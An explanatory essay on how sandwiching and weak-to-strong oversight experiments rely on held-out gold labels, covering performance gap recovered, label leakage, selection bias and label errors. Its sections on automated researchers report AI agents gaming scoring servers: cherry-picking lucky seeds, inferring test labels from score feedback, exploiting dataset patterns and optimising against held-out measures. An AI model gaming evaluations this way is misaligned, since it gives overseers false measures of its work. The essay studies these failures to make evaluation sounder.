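# Trusted labels in sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments, and what could replace them beyond human competence

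## What do sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments measure?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. RLHF works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and it is unclear what training on that reviewer's ratings would produce.

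Researchers have proposed many oversight methods, procedures meant to let a weak supervisor get reliable work out of a stronger system. In debate, a model argues both sides of a question in front of a human judge. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer so that a person can rate it more accurately. Other methods instead change how the stronger model learns from the supervisor's flawed judgements. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

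To learn whether supervision of a stronger system worked, someone has to know the right answers, but the most important case is one where the supervisor doesn't. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments get around this by starting with a task that somebody can check, giving the supervision to a party that can't, and using the correct answers only to score the result. Researchers call these answers gold labels, trusted labels or ground truth. The labels count as held-out if the supervisor never sees them and the researchers don't use them to train the stronger system or to make any choices while developing the method.

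### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the older design, in 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts, hence the name, and test whether the non-experts can get the model to perform as if the experts had supervised it.

Cotra's leading example was medical advice. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but it has also memorised outdated and debunked research and a lot of uninformed medical talk from social media. There is no reason to expect it to draw on the good material by default. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) retells the example as an experiment. Non-clinicians try to prompt or train the model to give only appropriate advice, without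 ever asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and rest on consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. That could fail, since a model can be consistently wrong. Clinicians review the advice at the end to judge whether the non-clinicians succeeded.

The design has three roles:

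- The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do it reliably nor check the model's work.
- The model has most or all of the necessary skill and knowledge, but doesn't reliably apply it.
- The expert evaluators have everything the task requires and judge in good faith. Their supervision stands for the best signal anyone could give the model, and they take part only as a point of reference.

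The non-experts may use any tool or technique except help from the experts, which includes anything the experts wrote beforehand.

Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply asked. Under these definitions, sandwiching measures how much of a model's existing ability weak supervision can bring out. Teaching the model new abilities is a separate problem, so a task that the model fails even after good training is unsuitable for the experiment.

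The work runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, check its behaviour and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review the model and compare it with one they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method, then repeat the process. The outer loop ends with a judgement on whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

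The repetition is meant to make the outer loop unnecessary. Bowman and colleagues want methods that let people complete the inner loop confidently and correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. They reason that a method that has done this will probably also work, at least in some important respects, when the model outperforms every expert and nobody can run the outer loop. This extrapolates from tasks that experts can check to tasks that they can't, and most of the disagreement about the approach is about how far to trust that extrapolation.

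Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a software user who cannot fully specify what they want or verify what they get. The model writes a requirements document for the product, and an expert evaluates the outcome. The measure of success is the gap in alignment between non-expert and expert supervision.

### The first trial

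Nobody had tested Cotra's proposal when Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a small experiment to find out whether suitable tasks existed. They simplified the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key instead of live experts.

One set of questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. On these questions, the participants lacked knowledge. The other set came from QuALITY, a reading test on short stories of about 5,000 words. Here they lacked time, because a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read and they had five minutes per question. Their assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which Anthropic had trained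 with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. They used it through a chat window and could reset the conversation whenever they suspected that the model's earlier replies had led it into a mistake. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

The researchers hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after every question, which departed from the protocol. The published figures exclude one person per task, who did far better alone than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU) and also beat the model, breaking the assumption that the supervisor is weaker than the model. Leaving these people out is defensible for that reason, though Bowman and colleagues admit that it makes cases where the model's help is useless harder to see.

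| Accuracy, in per cent | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

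On MMLU, people scored 57% unaided, the model reached 66% at best, and people using the model reached 75%. Pooling four assisted people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 78%. The "best prompting method" was a fairly serious attempt to get the most out of the model without a person. The model reasoned through each question 20 times, and the researchers kept the line of reasoning that a separate scoring model rated highest. People using the model still beat this method by about ten points on both tasks. Their notes give some idea of how. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and checked it against the text.

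With 100 questions per condition, sampling error on an accuracy of 75% is up to about four points, so a ten-point lead on two tasks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The comparison with experts is less reliable. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of experts would score, and nobody had measured it. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured on people, who had no time limit. The experiment measured whether a person and a model together beat either of them alone. It could not make the comparison that Cotra's design calls for, between a model aligned by non-experts and one aligned by experts, because the participants never trained the model.

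A supervisor who gets 78% of answers right is in a much better position if they know which 78%. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, but it also doubled the average mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy, from 6 points to 12. On the questions where the pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. On the stories, by contrast, the mismatch fell from 17 points to 7. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made the claims sound plausible and gave them little means of checking. Bowman and colleagues conclude that simple conversation with a model is not good enough for high-stakes supervision, and the 81% figure seems to me the strongest reason to agree.

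Later researchers have read the result with some caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of AI oversight, discusses the finding alongside other studies of human-AI teams, in which the benefits depended heavily on the task. Bowman and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much and lowered the team's performance.

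### Replacing the person with a small model

Experiments with people are slow, and ten participants answering a few hundred questions reveal little about how supervision changes as models grow. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, designed the weak-to-strong experiment, which has no human participants. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model, the student, stands in for the superhuman system. The experiment can use any pair of models and any task with gold labels.

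Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can improve their own supervision, for instance by questioning the model cleverly. Burns and colleagues instead take the supervisor's mistakes as given and test whether a student can do better than the flawed labels it learns from. The student might do better because a large language model has learned from a great deal of text before anyone gives it a task. If it can write complicated code, it should already have some grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to show which ability to use. But training on flawed labels also rewards the student for reproducing the flaws. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes.

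For each task the procedure has three steps:

1. Create the weak supervisor. The researchers train a small model on gold labels for one half of the training data. They then run it on the other half and keep its predictions, mistakes included, as weak labels.
2. Train the student. They train the large model on the weak labels alone, and score it on a test set. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
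3. Train a model for comparison. They train the same large model on gold labels and score it on the same test set. This result is the strong ceiling.

The strong ceiling serves the same purpose as the experts in a sandwiching experiment. It estimates what the large model can do with good supervision, and Burns and colleagues describe it as corresponding, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows". The procedure uses gold labels to train the supervisor and the comparison model and to compute all three scores, but not to train the student.

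### Performance gap recovered

To sum up an experiment in one number, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Weak performance is the supervisor's score. The denominator is the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, and the numerator is how much of that gap the student closes. A student scores 0 if it matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its supervisor.

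One of their smaller experiments used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, as a classification task. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% right. The student was a larger and more recent vision model that had learned from images without any labels, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's guesses as training labels and 74.9% with gold labels. It therefore gained 7.6 points over its supervisor (64.2 − 56.6) out of a possible 18.3 (74.9 − 56.6), so the PGR is 7.6 ÷ 18.3, or about 41.5%.

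A second, smaller vision model in the same experiment reached only 60.7% accuracy under AlexNet's supervision, but its ceiling was 63.7%, which gives it a PGR of nearly 58%. This student is less accurate than the first but has a higher PGR, because PGR measures how well the supervision drew out what a particular student could do. Accuracy is the better basis for choosing which system to use. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the two are 70% and 72%, one extra point of student accuracy, easily within the noise of a modest test set, raises the PGR by 50 percentage points.

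In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a PGR of 1 stands for "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver". In practice, the ceiling is the score of one more training run on a limited amount of data, and a student can exceed it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with a method called ANCHOR beat the gold-label reference by an average of 0.11 points when tested on the kind of data they had trained on. What the gap between student and ceiling measures also depends on which ceiling the researchers choose. On a new kind of data, the ANCHOR students scored 5.45 points below a model trained on gold labels from that new data. Only 0.23 of those points came from weak supervision. The rest came from the move to new data, and a student trained on gold labels from the original data would have lost them too.

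### What naive training recovered

Burns and colleagues first tried the simplest version of step 2, which they call naive. They trained the student on the weak labels without trying to stop it from learning the mistakes. Their models all belonged to the GPT-4 family of 2023, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. In their results, "GPT-2-level" means a small model from this family that is comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, not GPT-2 itself.

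The first group of tasks consisted of 22 standard language datasets on topics such as ethics, common-sense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so that guessing scores 50%. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the two. This share rose with the size of both models, and its median was about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the weak labels, raised that 25% to nearly 80%.

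Reward modelling went much worse. A reward model is the component of RLHF that learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and its predictions then serve as the training signal for the assistant. Burns and colleagues used the comparison data from which OpenAI had built ChatGPT's reward models, with the human raters' choices as gold labels. Naive students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. (On chess puzzles, the third kind of task, the results were mixed.)

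The contrast matters because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies train assistants. If a large model learns little more than its weak supervisor's view of which answers are good, then a superhuman model under human supervision might do the same. Burns and colleagues drew that conclusion, with the qualification "without additional work", but they could not explain why the models did so much better on the language tasks. Part of the reason may be that questions much like those in the language datasets probably appeared in the models' original training text, which could make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

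These figures describe plain training on models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the design and the measure are still used. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied both to a dataset of chat preferences, with a small open model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents had no gold labels in their working environment, but they could send predictions to a remote server that returned a score. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the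 noise. The PGR of 0.97 therefore applies only to one pair of models and one dataset, and measuring it required gold labels.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on trusted labels in a footnote to their third step. For tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, they write, "we will not have access to ground truth labels". They use such labels for now, for scientific and evaluation purposes. The tasks they describe are uncheckable, meaning that no available person, machine or event supplies a trustworthy label in time. Researchers could still train a student on a weak supervisor's labels for these tasks, but they could not calculate any of the three scores in the PGR formula.

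## Why must the supervisor never see the labels, and how do they leak?

An experiment on a checkable task can predict what will happen on an uncheckable one only if the researchers could have done everything except the final scoring without gold labels. If someone looks at the right answers and adjusts the method, even slightly, the experiment measures the adjusted method. Nobody could make that adjustment on an uncheckable task, so researchers would have to use the unadjusted method, which the experiment never measured.

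Cotra made withholding the labels from the supervisor a condition of the whole approach. In the appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the post that proposed sandwiching, Cotra asks what to do once a model beats every human at a task like stock-picking, so that no expert-trained model is left to compare it with. Cotra's starting assumption is that tools that helped less capable people match more capable ones will probably keep working, because there is no particular reason for them to stop when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. For this assumption to hold, similar tools must have worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, and their builders must not have used the experts' knowledge. For example, if clinicians corrected a helper model's explanations of medical terms during training, its success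 with non-clinicians is poor evidence about a field where nobody can make such corrections.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, put the condition more bluntly in a comment on the post, writing that sandwiching requires the experts to be "completely and totally absent" while the model trains, which also rules out using any data they produced. Wentworth expected many readers to miss this, although it is what makes the problem interesting. Cotra endorsed the passage in a reply and said the post should have emphasized it more.

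Wentworth compares sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Someone who is both will usually write a better contract, and people have had centuries to close that gap without finding a good general way to do it. A second lawyer could check the first one's work, but that only adds another expert. Wentworth gave 80% odds that nobody will solve sandwiching in a way that works across fields without major conceptual progress, and predicted that the most impressive-looking solutions would be ones that avoided the hard part. Cotra thought it was too early to say how hard the problem was, given how little work had gone into it. Keeping the labels from the supervisor is important on either view, and if the problem is hard, an unnoticed leak is the most likely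 explanation for an easy success.

The rule allows some uses of gold labels. In the weak-to-strong design, the small supervisor trains on gold labels, but only on a separate half of the data, and this just determines how competent it is. In the outer loop of a sandwiching project, researchers can use experts' verdicts to revise the oversight method. Though this looks more like a breach, it is legitimate development work as long as nobody counts those verdicts as evidence that the method works. That evidence has to come from a new task, on which the non-experts get no help from the experts' verdicts.

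### Telling the supervisor the answers

Bowman and colleagues deliberately leaked the labels, revealing each answer so that participants would learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers argue that the questions were too varied for anyone to learn facts they could reuse. They also had everyone finish the 100 questions with the model before starting the 100 without it, so any learning would have raised the unaided score and made the model's contribution look smaller.

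Five of the eight participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was only 0.7%. This is weak reassurance, because each person answered 50 questions per half, so chance alone would move the eight-person average by about three points, and a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The participants also learned which strategies to trust, which a supervisor on an uncheckable task cannot learn. Bowman and colleagues concede that showing the answers removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, recognising for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. For later studies they planned to let participants practise on a different task instead.

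Labels also reached the model. In the strongest prompting method on the MMLU exam questions, the researchers put five solved questions before each new one. They call this method artificially strong and say they kept it for comparison because the participants saw some labels too. Both sides of the ten-point lead on MMLU therefore had some access to the answers. The comparison may still be roughly fair, but neither score measures performance without an answer key.

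The researchers also used the answer key to decide who counted as a non-expert, leaving out two people who scored too well alone. The one on the reading task scored 89%, against an average of 49% for the others. If both had stayed in, the unaided average would have been about 63% on MMLU instead of 57%, and about 57% on the reading task instead of 49%. Bowman and colleagues call this a "real but unavoidable selection effect", but they could perhaps have avoided it by screening candidates beforehand on a separate set of questions, so that the questions behind the published scores played no part in the choice.

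They did guard against one less obvious leak. They had read many of the questions while piloting the experiment, so they ran everything on the benchmarks' validation questions, which exist for development work, and left the official test questions unread.

### Stopping training at the best moment

Burns and colleagues found that when a student trained on weak labels is much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rises and then falls well before it has gone through the training data once. The student seems to pick up the task early in training and later also the supervisor's characteristic mistakes. Anyone with gold labels can score the student at intervals during training and keep the best version.

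On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over letting the training run to its end. On reward modelling the gain was about 5 points, which is large given that naive students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" (their quotation marks) and say that it "does not constitute a valid method". A supervisor without gold labels could instead stop training when the student agrees best with held-out weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried this too, and on the language tasks it scored 10 points lower than stopping on gold labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore seems to give only about a third of the benefit. Some of the rest is luck, since the best of several noisy scores is on average too high, and Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason.

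Stopping on gold labels is an invalid method, but researchers can still learn from the 15 points it adds. They estimate how much a student loses by copying its supervisor's errors, a loss that a legitimate method could try to prevent. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions seems to prevent some of it. For large gaps between student and supervisor, stopping on gold labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points with naive training but only about 5 with the confidence term.

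Older research on weakly supervised learning, which trains models on cheap, unreliable labels, had already shown how much this kind of selection can matter. The best recent methods used a small set of clean labels only to choose between versions of a model, but *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that their apparent success depended entirely on those labels. The paper compared choosing by clean labels, choosing by weak labels, and using randomly chosen training settings with no validation data. With clean labels, every method produced a model that was better than the weak labels it had learned from. With weak labels, the models barely beat the weak labels and were no better than those with random settings. The methods also failed to beat the much simpler approach of training a model directly on the clean validation set.

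The students in the weak-to-strong experiments beat their supervisors on almost every task without early stopping on gold labels, so their improvement is not just an effect of selection. But weak-to-strong methods often differ by only a few points of PGR, and selection on gold labels can easily produce a difference of that size.

### Choosing the winner by its score

Even if no model ever sees a gold label, a researcher can leak information from the labels by scoring many methods against them and publishing the best. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they checked their students against gold labels many times during development. To protect the final results, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end. This is a good safeguard because luck on the smaller models should not carry over to a model that played no part in choosing the method.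 It is weaker for chess and reward modelling, where the footnote mentions holding out only the model, not any tasks.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large the problem can get. Suppose a team makes 1,000 training runs that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them on the same kind of test with 500 questions. By chance, the measured scores will spread around 70% with a standard deviation of

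√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05 percentage points.

The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best run will therefore score about 76.6%, 6.6 points above its true accuracy. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 20 points apart, the team's PGR will be too high by 6.6 ÷ 20, or about 0.33.

| Equally good runs tried | Expected lucky gain of the best run | Effect on PGR with a 20-point gap |
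|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 0.16 |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 0.33 |

This assumes that the runs' scores are independent, which is the worst case. In practice, 1,000 versions of one student answer the same 500 questions and get many of the same ones wrong. If the scores of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, the lucky gain from 1,000 runs drops to about 3 points, or 0.15 PGR. Real runs also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead will be genuine, but the team can't tell which part from the score alone. Quadrupling the number of questions only halves the lucky gain.

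Testing the winner once on fresh questions removes the bias, since its expected score goes back to the true 70%. Trying fewer methods is a poor substitute. In the table, going from 1,000 runs to 10 only halves the error.

### Automated researchers with a scoring server

A human team can run only so many experiments, which limits how much it can select on the test set. Wen and colleagues removed most of that limit in a weak-to-strong experiment where nine AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the researchers' own 0.23. Each agent worked in a separate computing environment and started from a different vague research direction, and the agents shared findings and code. Together they used 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, and a single training run took under two hours.

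The researchers knew that the agents might look for shortcuts, so they kept the labels out of the agents' environments and drew part of the chat test from different benchmarks than the training data. In a second set of tasks, which asked whether a piece of code was correct, they balanced right and wrong answers at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't score well just by guessing that hard problems had wrong solutions. But the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues admit that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data used to choose between versions rather than for the final measurement.

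The agents found several ways to raise their scores without improving the supervision:

- They trained the same method with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make each run come out slightly differently), kept the luckiest model, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation.
- They worked out some of the test labels from the way the returned score responded to changes in their predictions.
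- They found patterns in the datasets that gave away the answers. On the maths problems, for instance, the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the coding task, they could group solutions by the model that had written them, and some groups were right more often than others.
- On the coding task they also ran the programs against tests of their own, and so needed neither the weak supervisor nor the student's knowledge.

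Only the lucky seeds and the inferred labels depend on the scoring server. The dataset patterns and the code tests would be available without it, and removing labels doesn't protect against them. They still invalidate the experiment, because they lead to right answers without any learning from a weak supervisor, and such shortcuts may not exist on a task whose answers nobody can check.

Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries and that the hacks don't invalidate the results. That is probably broadly right. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is more than twice the gain from luck in the table's worst case, and the agents' best method kept some of its advantage on new datasets, though not on a production model. The 0.97 figure is less reliable, because it is the best score from an unlimited number of submissions and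 the filter could only remove hacks that the researchers recognised. They had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Other teams have seen similar behaviour. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), from Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents submitted findings for about 16 hours and saw their held-out scores on a shared leaderboard. In a run that the human researcher had judged a success, one agent called the public measure uninformative and began to optimise directly against the held-out one. Another decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to exploit the noise. The team found these episodes only by pausing agents partway through and asking them what they were trying to do. In its most successful run, the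 agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it further, they built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. A repeat of the run went much the same way.

### Capped submissions and fresh datasets

Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of scored submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any limit that left the agents enough feedback to do research, they budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

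A comment on the Arcadia Impact post describes a small case of this. The commenter asked Claude Fable to write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, and allowed it 20 submissions to a scored validation set. The instructions explained that the real goal was performance on a separate, hidden test set. The last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, which wasted most of the budget on something that made no sense as a way to do well on the hidden test. A hidden test set still gives a valid final measurement, but it doesn't stop an agent from wasting its time trying to get a lucky validation score.

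Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method that agents discover on entirely new datasets, and having the agents work on several domains at once so that tricks specific to one dataset help less. It is hard to say how new the data has to be. In their maths and coding tasks, the test included questions from a different source or a higher difficulty level, which is a standard way to catch shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. When the researchers moved two methods to new datasets, they kept the methods fixed but allowed the training settings to change. Choosing those settings by gold-label score would turn the new dataset into a validation set too.

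A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), went further in separating the choice of a method from the measurement. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. This was not a weak-to-strong experiment, but it had the same problem of agents optimising a score. The agents submitted trained models instead of lists of predictions and never saw the test questions. Each had to write a description of its method before getting a result, and another model checked the code against that description. For each behaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. They used it to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so by their own account it was a validation set. The final test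 was an automated audit, in which one model holds conversations with another to provoke the bad behaviour. The researchers did not use the audit results to choose anything, and the methods did well on it for almost every behaviour.

When Chen and colleagues compare the agents with human researchers, they point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and therefore "biased upwards". A search of the agents' records after each run flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none is among the methods that the study reports. The 39 cases are probably a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8, the model that the agents ran on, also confirmed them.

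Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards have limits. They search for cheating only after the fact, and their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might overfit the held-out data or tamper with the scoring. The setup also needs a behaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Research that is hard to supervise may have no benchmark to optimise or hold back.

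## What happens to the score when the student knows more than the labellers?

The calculations so far have treated gold labels as correct. On expert-level questions many of them are wrong, and the strongest models are now often more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key. The score then measures agreement with the labellers rather than correctness. How misleading it is depends mostly on whether the student and the labellers make the same mistakes.

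### Independent errors

Take a task with only two possible answers, such as judging whether a solution is correct or flawed. Call the student's true accuracy s and the labels' accuracy a. Assume that their errors are independent, so the student is no more likely to slip on a question that the labellers got wrong than on any other. The student matches the label when both are right, which has probability sa. It also matches when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − s)(1 − a). Therefore:

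expected agreement = sa + (1 − s)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)s

If the labels are right 90% of the time, this becomes 0.1 + 0.8s. A supervisor, student and strong ceiling with true accuracies of 70%, 85% and 95% will then score 66%, 78% and 86%. All three scores are too low, but PGR comes out the same either way:

- from the true accuracies, (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.6
- from the measured scores, (0.78 − 0.66) ÷ (0.86 − 0.66) = 0.6

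Subtracting one score from another removes the constant 0.1, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor of 0.8. The constant and factor cancel in the same way for any label accuracy except 50%. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 25 points to 20, so chance in the choice of test questions affects PGR more.

The measured PGR changes little here if the labels are worse on hard questions. Suppose they are perfect on the easier half of the test and 80% right on the harder half. If the supervisor scores 90% and 50% on the two halves, the student 95% and 75%, and the ceiling 100% and 90%, the averages are the same as before and the measured PGR is 0.59 instead of 0.60.

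Researchers who know how often the labellers err can also recover the true accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula, which covers labellers who wrongly accept bad answers and wrongly reject good ones at different rates. In the symmetric case above, a measured 78% converts back to (0.78 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 85%. But it is hard to find out how accurate the labellers are. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking, and made some of them by inserting errors into genuine sentences. This measures the specialists on claims that somebody could already settle, and they may do worse on the rest.

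### Shared errors

Now suppose a student has learned to reproduce the labellers' answers exactly, mistakes included. It is right only 90% of the time, but it agrees with the labels 100% of the time. It therefore scores higher than a student that is always right, which agrees with the labels only 90% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with labels | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
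| Supervisor | 70% | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| Student | 85% | 78% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong ceiling | 95% | 86% | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 90% | 100% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Perfect student | 100% | 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The copier and the perfect student both have a measured PGR above 1. A PGR above 1 is correct for the perfect student, because it is better than the ceiling. The copier's measured PGR is even higher, although it is worse than the ceiling.

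Most real students will fall between copying and independence. If e is the share of questions on which the student and the labels are both wrong, agreement on a two-answer task is s + a − 1 + 2e. A student's measured accuracy therefore rises two points for every point of its mistakes that moves onto questions the labellers also got wrong, even if its true accuracy stays the same. With independent errors, the 85% student shares the labellers' mistake on 1.5% of questions. If a training method raised that share to 5% without changing true accuracy, the student's score would rise from 78% to 85% and its PGR from 0.60 to 0.95, which is larger than most published gains from new methods.

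A score above the labels' accuracy is a warning sign, because a student whose errors are independent of the labellers' can't score that high. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished a turn, applies this check. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, an estimate based on 197 clips scored by one listener. A model scoring much higher would have to be reproducing some of the labellers' errors. The best model reached 86%, so the check raised no concern. But the check misses the student in the previous paragraph, whose inflated 85% is still below the labels' 90%.

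Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, may have found a real case of a model copying label errors. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the key, which usually means the key is wrong. Most of the reward models matched these suspect labels about as rarely as other models did, averaging 38%. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched them 78% of the time, and it also ranks high on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Those datasets may have included the benchmark's sources, or the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark. Land and Bikel can't tell which explanation is right using only the models' answers.

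A student can become a copier without seeing any test labels. If the people who labelled the test questions also labelled the supervisor's training data and have consistent blind spots, the supervisor can learn those blind spots and pass them on to the student through its weak labels.

### Why the ceiling stops being a ceiling

Label errors affect the strong ceiling in both training and scoring. Random errors do limited damage in training. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that train on examples they generate themselves, summarises earlier theory that noise independent of the input leaves the best solution unchanged even at substantial noise rates, while noise concentrated on the model's existing errors reinforces those errors. With enough data, a model trained on labels with random errors can therefore become more accurate than its labels and still serve as a ceiling.

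If the labellers' errors follow a pattern, the large model learns it. In the extreme case it becomes the copier, with a true accuracy of 90% and a score of 100%. A student that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the labellers', beats this ceiling, and its true PGR is (0.95 − 0.70) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = 1.25. But its measured score is 86%, so its measured PGR is (0.86 − 0.66) ÷ (1.00 − 0.66) = 0.59. A researcher would conclude that weak supervision had recovered little more than half of what the model could do.

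Once the student knows more than the labellers, the ceiling estimates how well the model can imitate them instead of what it knows. This may already be true of the reward-modelling task, where part of the large gap between student and ceiling could come from the ceiling model's skill at predicting the human raters' habits, though nobody has measured how much. Burns and colleagues expect future models to know a lot about human behaviour, which would make people easier to imitate than a small model.

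### How often expert answer keys are wrong

The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test frontier models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced the exam, estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full.

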